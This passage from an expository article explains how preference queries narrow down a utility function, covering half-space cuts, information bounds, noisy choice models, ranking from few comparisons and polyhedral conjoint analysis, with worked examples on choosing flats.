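# How preference queries narrow down a utility function

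## What one answer reveals about a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options. The person prefers option A to option B exactly when A has the higher number. Economists, marketing researchers and computer scientists use these functions as compact descriptions of taste, which let them predict a person's choice between any two options, including ones the person has never seen. Few people could write down their own utility function, but most can choose between options, so preference elicitation infers the function from their choices. Its basic unit is the query, a request to choose among two or more items.

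How much one answer reveals depends on what the questioner is willing to assume. With no assumptions at all, learning that someone prefers flat A to flat B reveals nothing about flats C and D. Most work therefore assumes that utility has a known form with a few unknown numbers in it, and the usual form is linear. Each item gets a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A flat might score 6 out of 10 for quiet and 5 for closeness to work, which makes it the vector (6, 5). A linear utility function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

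u(A) = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_N·A_N, or w·A for short.

The unknown weights w express the person's tastes. Linearity is a common assumption. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses it in most of its simulations, though it also simulates people who choose by something like a decision tree. In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*, Li and Xu (2026) let the features be any fixed functions of an item's raw attributes, so a utility that is nonlinear in price can still be linear in the weights.

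### One answer, one half-space

Suppose the person prefers A to B and has made no mistake. Then w·A is at least w·B, and moving everything to one side gives

w·(A − B) ≥ 0.

The questioner knows A and B, so the answer constrains w. Each candidate w is a point in space. The points where w·(A − B) = 0 are the weightings under which the two items are equally good. They form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. Weightings that favour A lie on one side, and those that favour B lie on the other. The answer cuts the space along this hyperplane, keeping the half-space consistent with it and ruling out the other.

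Each further answer restricts the utility function to another half-space. The overlap of these half-spaces, within whatever range the questioner allowed at the start, is the consistent set, which contains every utility function in the assumed class that agrees with every answer. Learning theorists call it the version space, and marketing researchers call it the feasible polyhedron. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, call it the ambiguity set. Their procedure is to pose a query, intersect the set with the half-space that the answer picks out, and repeat until the set is small enough. An overlap of half-spaces has no dents or holes, so the midpoint between two weightings in the set is also in the set. An estimate from the middle of the set therefore still agrees with everything the person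 has chosen.

The inequality depends only on the difference A − B. Wei and colleagues give the example of (3, 2, 1, 1, 1) against (2, 3, 1, 1, 1), which makes the same cut as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A questioner who wants a particular cut can therefore look for a pair that a person would find easy to judge. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference vector as the query, assuming that some pair of items exists for every direction. This may be roughly right for text that a language model can generate on demand, but a shop with forty products has only 780 pairs, and so at most 780 cuts to choose from.

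### Scale and offset

Adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between items unchanged, and multiplying every utility by 10 enlarges the differences without changing their signs. An error-free chooser gives the same answers in all these cases, so no number of queries can tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited error-free comparisons can't determine the scale of a reward function, the numerical score that a learning program is designed to maximise. Without an assumed formula for utility, choices between sure things reveal only an order. Choices between lotteries reveal more, but they still determine utility only up to scale and offset.

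Because neither the offset nor the scale of a utility function affects any choice, researchers set both by convention. A linear utility with no constant term has no offset, so only the scale needs to be set. Wei and colleagues make the weights sum to 1. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) makes them non-negative with a sum of 100, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues give the weight vector length 1. Each convention removes one unknown, so with N features the problem has dimension d = N − 1.

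Scaling the weights to unit length works whatever their signs, but dividing them by their sum works only if the sum is positive, since dividing by a negative number would reverse every preference. If someone dislikes most of the listed features, the sum may be negative, and the questioner would first have to recode some features, for example by replacing price with cheapness.

### Halving a single weight

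With two features and weights that sum to 1, one number is left to find. Let w be the weight on quiet and 1 − w the weight on closeness to work, with w somewhere between 0 and 1. If flat A is quieter by q points and flat B is closer by c points, the person prefers A when w·q ≥ (1 − w)·c, which rearranges to

w ≥ c/(q + c).

Each such query tests w against a threshold, which the questioner sets by choosing the pair of flats. The best first pair has its threshold at 1/2, and the best pair after that has its threshold at the midpoint of the remaining interval.

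| Query | Flat A (quiet, closeness) | Flat B (quiet, closeness) | Threshold | Choice | Interval left for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5) | (5, 6) | 1/2 | B | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | (8, 5) | (5, 6) | 1/4 | A | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3 | (9, 4) | (4, 7) | 3/8 | B | 1/4 to 3/8 |

Each answer halves the interval that contains w. After ten answers, the interval is 1/1024 wide and runs from about 0.2998 to 0.3008, so its midpoint is within 1/2048 of w.

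Suppose that after the third answer the questioner offers (6, 5) against (5, 7). The threshold is 2/3, and the weights consistent with the earlier answers all lie between 1/4 and 3/8, so they all favour the second flat. Asking the question would therefore rule out no weights. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, call a query ambiguous if earlier answers do not settle it. Their algorithm asks the person only ambiguous queries and deduces the other answers.

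Some queries reveal nothing about the weights because their answers are known in advance. If one flat is both quieter and closer, anyone with non-negative weights prefers it. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that if one item in every pair is better on every feature, no algorithm can recover the weights, however many error-free answers it collects.

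That theorem concerns passive learning, in which the learner receives queries drawn in advance or at random. In active learning, the learner chooses each query based on earlier answers, as in the table. Even with a single weight, active learning can need far fewer queries. If the thresholds are drawn uniformly at random and w is equally likely to be anywhere, ten answers leave an interval with an average width of 1/6. Reducing the average to 1/1024 takes 2,046 random queries. Spacing the thresholds evenly in advance only halves that number, to 1,023, while ten adaptive queries are enough to reach the same width.

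### The one-bit ceiling

No scheme can beat halving, because ten two-way questions can be answered in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, so they can sort the candidate weights into at most 1,024 groups. Halving already produces that many, all of equal width. In information theory terms, an answer to a pairwise query carries at most one bit. Jamieson and Nowak apply the same argument to rankings. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, which is more than 2²¹, so with no further assumptions any method needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case.

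The answer to a query gives at most one bit of information, and most queries give less. Calculating how much requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any answers. If all weights are equally likely and a query puts 90% of them on one side, the answer has a 90% chance of eliminating a tenth of the candidates and a 10% chance of eliminating nine tenths. On average, it gives 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a query whose answer is already certain.

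The maximum information one answer can give grows slowly with the number of items offered. A choice among K items has K possible outcomes, so it gives at most log₂ K bits, or 1.58 for three items, 2 for four and 3 for eight. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) describe this geometrically in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*. The K items divide the space of weights into K regions, one for each item that could be the top choice.

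A choice among K items yields K − 1 inequalities, as Toubia and colleagues point out, because the chosen item must be at least as good as each of the others. Because these inequalities all come from one choice, they can narrow the consistent set less than K − 1 separate answers can. Three well-chosen pairwise answers can cut the set to an eighth of its size, while one choice among four items, which also produces three inequalities, leaves a quarter if each item is the best option in an equal share of the set.

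### Measuring what remains

With one weight, "size" can only mean the width of an interval. In higher dimensions there are several measures, and they can disagree badly.

The obvious measure is volume, the amount of space the consistent set fills. A closely related measure is the entropy of the posterior, which is the prior updated by the answers. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Toubia and colleagues observe that with a uniform prior and no errors in the answers, the posterior is uniform over the consistent set. Its entropy is then log₂ of the volume, so each halving of the volume lowers the entropy by one bit. A query's information gain is the expected fall in entropy.

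Diameter is the greatest distance between two members of the set, and it can stay large even when the volume becomes very small. Suppose the flats have a third feature, light. Fix the weight on closeness at 1 (another way of setting the scale) and let the weights on quiet and light each lie between 0 and 1. The consistent set starts as a square with sides of length 1. If the questioner always offers two flats that are equally quiet, every cut runs in the same direction and halves the range for light. After twenty answers, the set is a strip of length 1 and height 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth. Its area is also about a millionth, and the answers have yielded their full twenty bits, but its diameter is about 1. The person may care about quiet as much as about closeness, or not at all. If the questioner had used ten queries on each weight, the area would be the same, but the set would be a square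 with a diameter of about 0.0014.

This happens outside toy examples. Wei and colleagues argue that an older, widely used marketing method lacks a convergence guarantee partly because its consecutive cuts can be nearly parallel. Their own method makes its cuts at right angles for that reason.

Tosh and Dasgupta (2017), in *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, argue for diameter on more general grounds. Any member of the consistent set could be the truth, so the diameter is the worst error one can make by settling on some member of it. Their work covers yes-or-no classification in general, and they measure the distance between two candidates by how often the two would answer a randomly drawn question differently. For someone who only wants to predict choices, this is a better measure than the distance between weight vectors. However, the diameter does not fall steadily. In the strip example, the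 first cut takes it from 1.41 to 1.12, and the other nineteen together only bring it down to 1.00. Tosh and Dasgupta therefore use the average distance between two randomly drawn members, which falls more steadily.

If the person only has to choose from a fixed list of items, one can instead count the rankings still possible. With a single weight w, the preference between any two flats switches at no more than one value of w. Ten flats make 45 pairs, so even before the first answer, at most 46 of the 3.6 million orders are possible. Once only one ranking is left, a more exact value of w would not change it. Regret, the utility lost by choosing an item other than the best one, can reach zero even sooner, because the same item may rank first under every value of w still possible.

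### When answers can be wrong

Everything so far assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the person in the two-feature flats example, whose true weight is 0.3, picks flat A in the first query by mistake, the interval becomes 1/2 to 1. If the next nine answers are all correct, each one moves the estimate towards the lower end, until w appears to lie between 0.500 and 0.501. The estimate is then off by 0.2, but the interval is exactly as narrow as before, so its width doesn't reveal the mistake. Toubia and colleagues describe this problem and avoid it by no longer discarding any weights. Each answer instead makes some weights less probable and others more so, and the posterior replaces the consistent set.

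How much an answer should change the probabilities depends on how people make mistakes. Under the constant-error model, every answer is wrong with the same probability p, which is below one half. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each weight by 1 − p if the weight agrees with the answer and by p if it does not, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With p = 0.1 and a uniform prior, the first choice of flat B puts 90% of the probability on the lower half of the interval and leaves 10% on the upper half, which later answers can increase.

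The logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model, makes errors likelier as the two items approach equal utility:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/σ)).

The number σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks towards zero, the person stops making errors, and as it grows, the answers approach random guesses. The first two flats in the table have utilities of 5.3 and 5.7, so the person picks the better one only 60% of the time with σ = 1, and about 98% of the time with σ = 0.1. The scale is still a convention. Li and Xu note that multiplying both the weights and σ by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The answers don't reveal the offset either, because the formula contains only the difference between the two utilities, as the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out.

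Errors of either kind slow the narrowing, but logistic errors also carry information about the size of the utility gap, which error-free answers never do. The larger the gap, the less often a person picks the worse item. For example, an error-free chooser would always pick flat (8, 6) over flat (5, 5), whatever the value of w. With logistic errors and σ known to be 1, someone with w = 0.3 picks the first flat 83% of the time and someone with w = 0.6 picks it 90% of the time, so enough repetitions would tell them apart. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik use this to explain why weights can be easier to recover from noisy answers than from perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues find the same for reward functions, and they stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Constant errors carry no information about the size of the gap, because the person picks the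 worse flat equally often whatever the gap is.

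## Ranking a list of items from few comparisons

Someone choosing from a fixed list often needs only the order of the items, not their exact utilities. The one-bit bound implies that ordering 100 items with no further assumptions takes at least 525 pairwise queries. Jamieson and Nowak proved that far fewer are enough on average if the items have known positions in a low-dimensional space and the person ranks them by distance from an ideal point.

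In this model, each item is a point in d-dimensional space, and the questioner knows all the points. The person's ideal item is also a point, called the reference point, which the questioner does not know. Utility falls with distance from it. The model suits features that people want in a certain amount, such as the size of a flat or the sweetness of a wine. A linear utility, where more of a feature is always better or always worse, is the extreme case in which the ideal lies infinitely far away. The unknowns are the d coordinates of the reference point, and their scale does not have to be fixed by convention because the reference point lies in the same space as the items.

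The person prefers A to B if the reference point is nearer to A, so the answer shows which side of a hyperplane the point is on. This hyperplane bisects the line between A and B at a right angle. With n items there are only n(n − 1)/2 of these hyperplanes, all fixed before the first query, and they divide the space into cells. Every comparison has the same answer throughout a cell, so each cell corresponds to exactly one ranking.

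### Counting the possible rankings

Let Q(n, d) be the number of cells for n items in d dimensions, provided the layout has no coincidences such as parallel bisectors. Then

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1)·Q(n − 1, d − 1), with Q(1, d) = 1 and Q(n, 0) = 1.

The first term is the number of cells before the nth item is added. The new item adds n − 1 bisectors, one for each earlier item. The old hyperplanes cut each new bisector into Q(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old cell in two.

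In the plane, the bisectors of three items A, B and C meet at a single point and make six cells, one for each possible order. A fourth item, D, adds three lines. Each new line crosses the old lines at three points, which divide it into four pieces. Each piece splits a cell in two, so each new line adds four cells. A point equally far from D, A and B is also on the bisector of A and B, so the new lines cross each other only at points on old lines, and these crossings create no extra pieces. The total is 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 cells, so only 18 of the 24 orders of four items can occur.

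The layout determines which six orders are missing. If D lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the six orders that put D last are impossible, because the point of a triangle farthest from any given location is always a corner. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ*, describe the same geometry as an election in which voters rank candidates by closeness on the issues, so a centrist surrounded by three rivals is nobody's last choice. They give the number of possible orders of n items in the plane as (3n⁴ − 10n³ + 21n² − 14n + 24)/24, which produces the figures below.

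| Items | Pairs | Rankings possible in the plane | Minimum queries in the plane | Minimum queries without a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 916 | 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 12,092,026 | 24 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 124,584,207,751 | 37 | 8,530 |

The minimums follow from the one-bit bound. For a fixed number of dimensions, Q(n, d) grows like n^(2d)/(2^d·d!), so the minimum is roughly 2d·log₂ n. It grows in proportion to the number of dimensions but only with the logarithm of the number of items. In the plane, ten times as many items add only 13 or 14 queries. For 100 items, the minimum is 13 queries on a line, 24 in the plane and 35 in three dimensions. With 99 or more dimensions, every order of 100 items is possible, so the map does not lower the minimum.

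Regular layouts allow fewer rankings because different pairs can share a bisector. Carbonero and colleagues prove that n points allow at least 2n − 2 rankings, the number allowed when the points are equally spaced on a line. For 100 points, equal spacing on a line gives 198 possible rankings, compared with 4,951 for irregular spacing.

### Asking only ambiguous queries

Suppose four flats are 1, 4, 6 and 10 kilometres from the city centre along one road, and a tenant prefers flats closer to an unknown ideal distance r. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the flats one at a time in random order. Say it starts with the flats at 1 and 4. The tenant prefers the one at 4, so r is above their midpoint, 2.5. The next flat, at 6, has midpoints of 3.5 and 5 with the first two, so both comparisons are ambiguous and the algorithm asks about them. The tenant prefers 4 to 6 and 6 to 1, which puts r between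 3.5 and 5. The flat at 10 has midpoints of 5.5, 7 and 8 with the others. All three are above the interval, so this flat must come last. Three answers give the full order 4, 6, 1, 10, and the algorithm doesn't need to ask about the other three pairs.

The procedure is the same in more dimensions. Earlier answers confine the reference point to a cell, and a comparison with a new item is ambiguous only if its bisector passes through that cell. The algorithm checks this by testing whether the cell has points on both sides of the bisector.

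Ambiguous queries quickly become rare as more items are ranked. After k items there are on the order of k^(2d) cells. A new bisector has one dimension fewer than the space, so it passes through only about k^(2(d − 1)) of them, a share of order 1/k². With 50 items ranked in the plane, a new bisector crosses 1,226 of the 731,326 cells, or about one in 600. If the reference point is equally likely to be in any cell, this is also the chance that the query is ambiguous. Comparing the 51st item with the 50 earlier ones then produces only 0.08 ambiguous queries on average, so the algorithm can usually place the item without asking anything.

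Placing item k + 1 therefore takes on the order of d/k queries, and summing over the list gives a total on the order of d·log n. Jamieson and Nowak proved that if all possible rankings are equally likely, the average number of queries is at most a constant times d·log₂ n, which grows at the same rate as the minimum.

One step in the proof is only approximate. Jamieson and Nowak infer that if all rankings of the full list are equally likely, so are all rankings of the first k items, but their argument shows only that this holds on average. Cells that many later bisectors cross contain more of the final rankings, so the reference point is more likely to be in one of them. If all rankings of the first k items were equally likely, the expected number of ambiguous queries for 100 items in the plane would add up to about 21. That is impossible, because identifying one of 12,092,026 equally likely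 rankings takes at least 23.5 yes-or-no answers on average. The simulations described below still fit the predicted growth.

### Bad cases and random queries

Each side of a cell is part of the bisector of two items that are neighbours in the ranking, and crossing that side swaps the two items. The questioner has to ask about every such pair, since otherwise the swapped order would remain possible. Jamieson and Nowak place n items along a parabola and find a cell with n − 1 sides. If the reference point is in that cell, ranking 100 items takes at least 99 queries, even though the map has only two dimensions.

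Most cells are much simpler. With 100 items in the plane, the average cell has just under four sides, so about four answers would be enough to confirm a typical ranking. The questioner doesn't know in advance which four to ask for, and uses most of the 24 or more queries to find them.

A questioner who picks pairs at random has to hit every side of the cell by luck. A cell in the plane has at least two sides, so the chance that m random queries out of 4,950 settle the ranking is at most

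m(m − 1)/(4,950 × 4,949).

This probability reaches one half at about 3,500 queries, or about 4,160 for a cell with four sides. The result applies only to recovering the exact ranking. Answers to random queries will have settled most pairs long before then, which may be enough for someone who wants a rough order.

### The floor set by a finite list

In the road example, r lies between 3.5 and 5, and none of the six midpoints is inside that interval. The tenant could therefore answer every question about the four flats without revealing whether the ideal distance is 3.6 or 4.9 kilometres. With a finite list, the consistent set stops shrinking once it is a single cell, whereas a questioner who can design new items can keep halving the interval for as long as the person answers.

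That cell may be unbounded. In the plane, k lines with different slopes create 2k unbounded regions, so the 4,950 bisectors of 100 items create 9,900 unbounded cells. If the reference point is in one of them, the diameter of the consistent set stays infinite even after the person has compared every pair.

Only new items can divide the cell further, and most won't. If all cells are equally likely, a 101st item in the plane adds 100 comparisons, and the average number that the earlier answers don't determine is 0.04. The remaining uncertainty therefore matters little for ranking similar items, but it matters much more to someone who wants to build the person's ideal item, because the answers don't show where in the cell the ideal is.

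### When the person makes mistakes

Under the constant-error model, a single wrong answer can send the algorithm to the wrong cell. If repeating a query gives a fresh, independent answer, as it does when each answer comes from a different member of a group, the remedy is to ask every ambiguous query R times and take the majority. Jamieson and Nowak show that the resulting ranking is entirely correct with probability greater than

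1 − 2n·log₂(n)·e^(−(1 − 2p)²R/2).

For 100 items and a 95% chance of success, this formula gives 33 votes per query when p = 0.1 and 511 when p = 0.4 (rounding up to an odd number to avoid ties). Some queries may need closer to the higher figure under the logistic choice model. The bisectors of items with nearly equal utility tend to pass close to the reference point, so the most error-prone queries also tend to stay ambiguous the longest. Majority votes determine only the ranking, and estimating the reference point from noisy answers calls for a posterior over its possible positions.

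A person asked the same question twice may well repeat the same mistake. Jamieson and Nowak call such errors persistent. Two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items can be distinguished only by comparing those items. If errors are persistent and each answer is wrong with probability p, no method can tell the two rankings apart with probability above 1 − p.

To get round this, their algorithm uses other items to decide between A and B. It looks for items C that might rank between them, and has the person compare A with C and C with B. Each answer counts as a vote on the order of A and B. If C does lie between them, correct answers to both queries are votes for the true order. If C lies elsewhere, its votes cancel out on average. The algorithm adds up the votes from R such items, and if it can't find R of them, it skips the newer item.

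The guarantee for this method is weak on short lists. It assumes that at least a third of the possible witnesses lie between A and B, and it covers the correct order of only n/(2R + 1) items. With n = 100 and R = 15, the values in Jamieson and Nowak's experiment, that is four items. The bound on the probability of failure is also above 1 for these values, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, give an algorithm for ranking without a map. If p is below 1/4, it places every item within order log n places of its true position. The total displacement is order n, so the average item is off by a constant number of places. They prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate. If errors are independent and queries can be repeated, order n·log n comparisons recover the exact order with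 high probability. A map reduces the number of queries to order d·log² n, even with persistent errors, but Jamieson and Nowak then guarantee only an average displacement of at most order d·log n.

### Simulated items and sonar sounds

Jamieson and Nowak tested the error-free algorithm on 100 items placed at random in a cube of 1 to 100 dimensions. They ran 25 trials for each setting. The algorithm never used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of queries.

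The second experiment used human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. The task was to take each signal in turn and rank the others by their similarity to it. The judgements had already been collected, so the algorithm had to treat errors as persistent, since repeating a question would return the same answer. It used 14.5% of the comparisons with a two-dimensional map and 18.5% with a three-dimensional one. The two-dimensional figure is about 720 comparisons, or 30 times the minimum of 24, which is plausible when each decision draws on 15 witness signals and two answers about each.

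The rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs in two dimensions and 29% in three. Most of this error came from the map. Even when every signal's position was known, ranking by distance got 23% and 21% of pairs wrong, so asking fewer questions added only eight percentage points. The saving also leaves out the work of making the map, which Jamieson and Nowak built from the similarity data. The method is therefore most useful when a map already exists or when many people's rankings can be found using the same map.

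A map rarely fits everyone exactly. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 91.5% of the elections in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, fit no two-dimensional map. Three voters ranking eight candidates can be enough to rule out an exact fit. An imperfect map can still predict most comparisons, as the audio experiment shows, but the algorithm treats its deductions as certain, so it would carry the map's errors into the ranking.

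### Ranking without a map

Active learning can still help when nothing is known about the items, but the benefit depends on how their scores are spread. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, score each item by its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. Their algorithm keeps comparing each item with random others until its place is clear. An item whose score is g away from the nearest relevant boundary needs on the order of 1/g² comparisons.

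Passive learning uses as many comparisons on the easy items as on the hardest. If neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, finding the top k of n items takes on the order of n² active comparisons or n³ passive ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the top items all share one score and the rest share another, every item is equally hard to place, so active learning has almost no advantage over passive learning.

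Heckel and colleagues also ask whether assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has its own unknown utility, reduces the number of comparisons needed. If every answer is substantially noisy, it does so by at most a logarithmic factor. The reduction can be much larger when answers are nearly error-free, because the questioner can sort the items. Sorting doesn't require comparing A with C once A has beaten B and B has beaten C. For n items, it takes on the order of n·log n comparisons, while the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues takes on the order of n²·log n.

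Later tests favour sorting on noisy data too. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, ranked between 17 and 46 language models on each of three sets of pairwise judgements. Heckel and colleagues' algorithm used 52% to 73% of the judgements and gave the worst ranking on all three sets. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran standard sorting routines, gathering judgements on each pair until the evidence for one model was strong enough. They accepted a higher risk of error on pairs that needed many judgements to separate. This took about 7% to 22% of the judgements. On the set with 46 models, their version of quicksort used 9.7% of the judgements and reached 61.0% agreement with the data, against 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them. Some of the preferences were circular, and even siding with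 the majority on every pair would give only 63.7% agreement.

*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports a similarly disappointing result. With budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons, Heckel and colleagues' method estimated scores hardly more accurately than counting wins did, and it left many pairs unresolved. The method's stopping rule is cautious by design, and Heckel and colleagues found the constants in their theory conservative.

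If the answers are fixed and may form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), the natural goal is the order that contradicts the fewest of them. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2012) gives an algorithm that finds an order within a factor of 1 + ε of that minimum, using at most on the order of ε⁻⁶·n·log⁵ n adaptive queries. With about µ⁻²·n·log n random queries, one can find an order that contradicts at most µn² more answers than the best order does. But if the best order contradicts very few answers, this excess can be many times the minimum, and random sampling may need nearly every pair to get within a factor of 1 + ε. Ailon's result is mainly of theoretical interest, because with ε = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound falls below the total number of pairs only for lists of more than a trillion items.

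### Items with known attributes

Attributes can reduce the number of unknowns without assuming perfect answers. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues, 2024) combines the logistic choice model with a utility that is linear in d attributes. The uncertainty in its estimates grows with d, not with the number of items, much as in Jamieson and Nowak's theorem. Its algorithms choose pairs whose estimated choice probability is most uncertain. Unlike the algorithm that assumes error-free answers, they may ask about a close pair several times, because a single answer may be wrong.

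Choosing queries well gave a modest gain in a simulation that ranked 200 chest X-rays by apparent age, using 35 attributes. After 200 comparisons, the algorithm for choosing queries had 9% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for random queries. After about 1,060 comparisons, the error rates were 4% and 5%.

They also ranked 6,072 photographs by apparent age, this time using real human judgements. A model based only on 75 attributes extracted from each image improved quickly and then levelled off, probably because the attributes could not capture finer differences. TrueSkill, a rating system that ignores attributes and learns a separate score for each item, started slowly but kept improving. A hybrid model, which adds a correction for each photograph to a linear utility, improved quickly and did not level off.

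The corrections provide no information about photographs that nobody has compared yet. Bergström and colleagues tested this by training on 3,000 photographs for 10,000 comparisons and then adding 3,072 new photographs. The attribute model's error barely rose, while TrueSkill's rose sharply because it had no information about the new photographs. The hybrid's error rose moderately, since it could use attributes to roughly order the new photographs before anyone had compared them.

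## Finding the weights a customer puts on product features

With a fixed list of items, the consistent set can't shrink below a single cell. Market researchers can get past this limit because they usually ask about hypothetical products and can design a new pair for every query. They use conjoint analysis, the study of how much customers value each feature of a product, to find the weights themselves, called partworths. A firm that knows the partworths can predict how customers would respond to a camera that nobody has built yet.

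Few customers will answer more than a dozen or so questions, so each question has to reveal as much as possible. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) proposed choosing each question based on the same customer's earlier choices. Earlier researchers had adapted choice questions using only previous customers' answers.

### One round of the polyhedral method

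A good query in this method has four properties: neither product is better on every feature, the earlier answers leave both choices possible, the two choices are about equally likely, and neither choice leaves a long, thin set of possible weights. A query has all four properties if it cuts through the middle of the set of weights consistent with the earlier answers, at right angles to the set's longest direction.

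Finding the longest line through a set with many dimensions means comparing all its corners, which takes far too long during an interview. Toubia, Hauser and Simester instead approximate the shape of the set with an ellipsoid around its analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. A standard matrix calculation gives the ellipsoid's axes almost instantly.

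For example, suppose flats have scores from 0 to 10 for quiet, light and closeness to work, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A first answer has shown that the customer cares at least as much about quiet as about light. The next round has four steps:

1. Find the centre. The consistent set is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), listing the weights in the order quiet, light, closeness. Its analytic centre is (0.59, 0.16, 0.25).
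2. Find the longest axis of the ellipsoid. Along it, the weight on quiet rises almost exactly as fast as the weight on closeness falls. The axis meets the boundary of the triangle at (0.83, 0.17, 0) and (0.14, 0.14, 0.72).
3. Turn these two points into products. Imagine two customers with these weights who buy features on a budget, where a point of each feature costs its weight at the analytic centre. With a budget of 2.5, the first customer spends it all on quiet and gets 4.2 points. The second buys 10 points of closeness.
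4. Offer the real customer a choice between these two flats. Both have a utility of 2.5 at the analytic centre, so the cut passes through it. Choosing the close flat leaves 58% of the triangle, and choosing the quiet flat leaves 42%.

Real products often have features with only a few levels, so the imaginary customers can't always spend the whole budget. The cut then passes near the centre but not exactly through it. In the simulations, the budget was drawn at random and redrawn until the products differed, up to 30 times. For a choice among four products, the method uses the two longest axes, whose four ends give four imaginary customers.

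### Simulated customers and a business school

Toubia, Hauser and Simester tested the method on simulated customers who made logistic errors. Each customer answered 16 questions by choosing among four products, each with four features. They compared the method with random questions, a fixed set of questions for everyone, and a set tailored to the average customer. They measured the error in the estimated weights as a fraction of the average size of a weight.

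The polyhedral questions did best when answers were fairly accurate, but the size of their advantage depended on how the researchers estimated the weights. When customers differed widely, estimating with the analytic centre, which uses only the customer's own answers, gave an error of 0.54 for polyhedral questions and 0.81 for random ones. With hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that also learns from other customers' answers, the errors were 0.57 for polyhedral questions and 0.60 for random ones. When answers were unreliable and customers were similar, the fixed questions did better than the polyhedral ones, with an error of 0.96 compared with 1.03 under hierarchical Bayes.

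Doubling the number of questions from eight to 16 made the estimates only about 25% more accurate, partly because the questions have to narrow many weights at once. The four features have four levels each, which leaves 11 unknowns once the scale and offsets are fixed. Eight choices among four products give at most 16 bits of information, and spreading these evenly narrows each unknown by a factor of only 2^(16/11), or about 2.7. Errors in the answers reduce the gain further.

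The same arithmetic applies to the method's first real use, in which 354 people helped a business school redesign its executive programmes. Each person answered 12 questions, and each question was a choice among four programmes described by eight features. This problem has 17 unknowns, and 12 choices give at most 24 bits of information. At best, the volume of the consistent set falls to about one 17-millionth of its original size, but the range of a typical weight again shrinks by a factor of only about 2.7.

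The study showed that the questions were well balanced. At each stage, the current estimate correctly predicted about a quarter of the remaining choices, as expected if respondents were equally likely to choose any of the four programmes. The final estimates agreed with all 12 answers from every respondent, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because every possible answer to a polyhedral question leaves part of the consistent set. The answers therefore can't contradict one another, even if some are mistakes. The study did not compare the method with other ways of choosing questions because the school needed a single questionnaire.

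### What a central cut guarantees

Central cuts work well because any cut through the centroid, or centre of mass, of a convex set leaves at most 1 − 1/e of its volume, or about 63%, on either side, in any number of dimensions. Branko Grünbaum published this theorem in 1960. Sixteen queries that each cut through the centroid therefore reduce the volume at least a thousandfold, whatever the customer answers, while ten would be enough if each query halved the volume exactly.

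The theorem does not apply to the polyhedral method, because the analytic centre is usually not the centroid. For a triangle, a cut through the centroid leaves at most 5/9 of the area, about 56%. The cut in the flat example can leave 58% of the area.

Even cuts through the centroid do not guarantee accurate weights, because the theorem limits the volume of the remaining region, not its diameter. In the earlier example, every cut that produced the long strip went through the centroid, yet the weight on quiet remained completely unknown.

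Toubia, Hauser and Simester cut across the longest axis to avoid such strips. This works well in practice, but Wei and colleagues note that nobody had proved that the set always shrinks to a single point. One obstacle is that the imaginary customers' purchases determine the cut, so it isn't always at right angles to the axis. In the flat example it is off by 11 degrees. Consecutive cuts can also be nearly parallel, and the ellipsoid doesn't guarantee that the diameter falls at any fixed rate.

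### Cuts at right angles

Wei and colleagues get a guarantee by choosing the cuts first and then designing products to match them. Their method starts with the smallest ball, with centre c and radius r, that contains the consistent set. With N features, each round consists of d = N − 1 cuts through c, all at right angles to one another.

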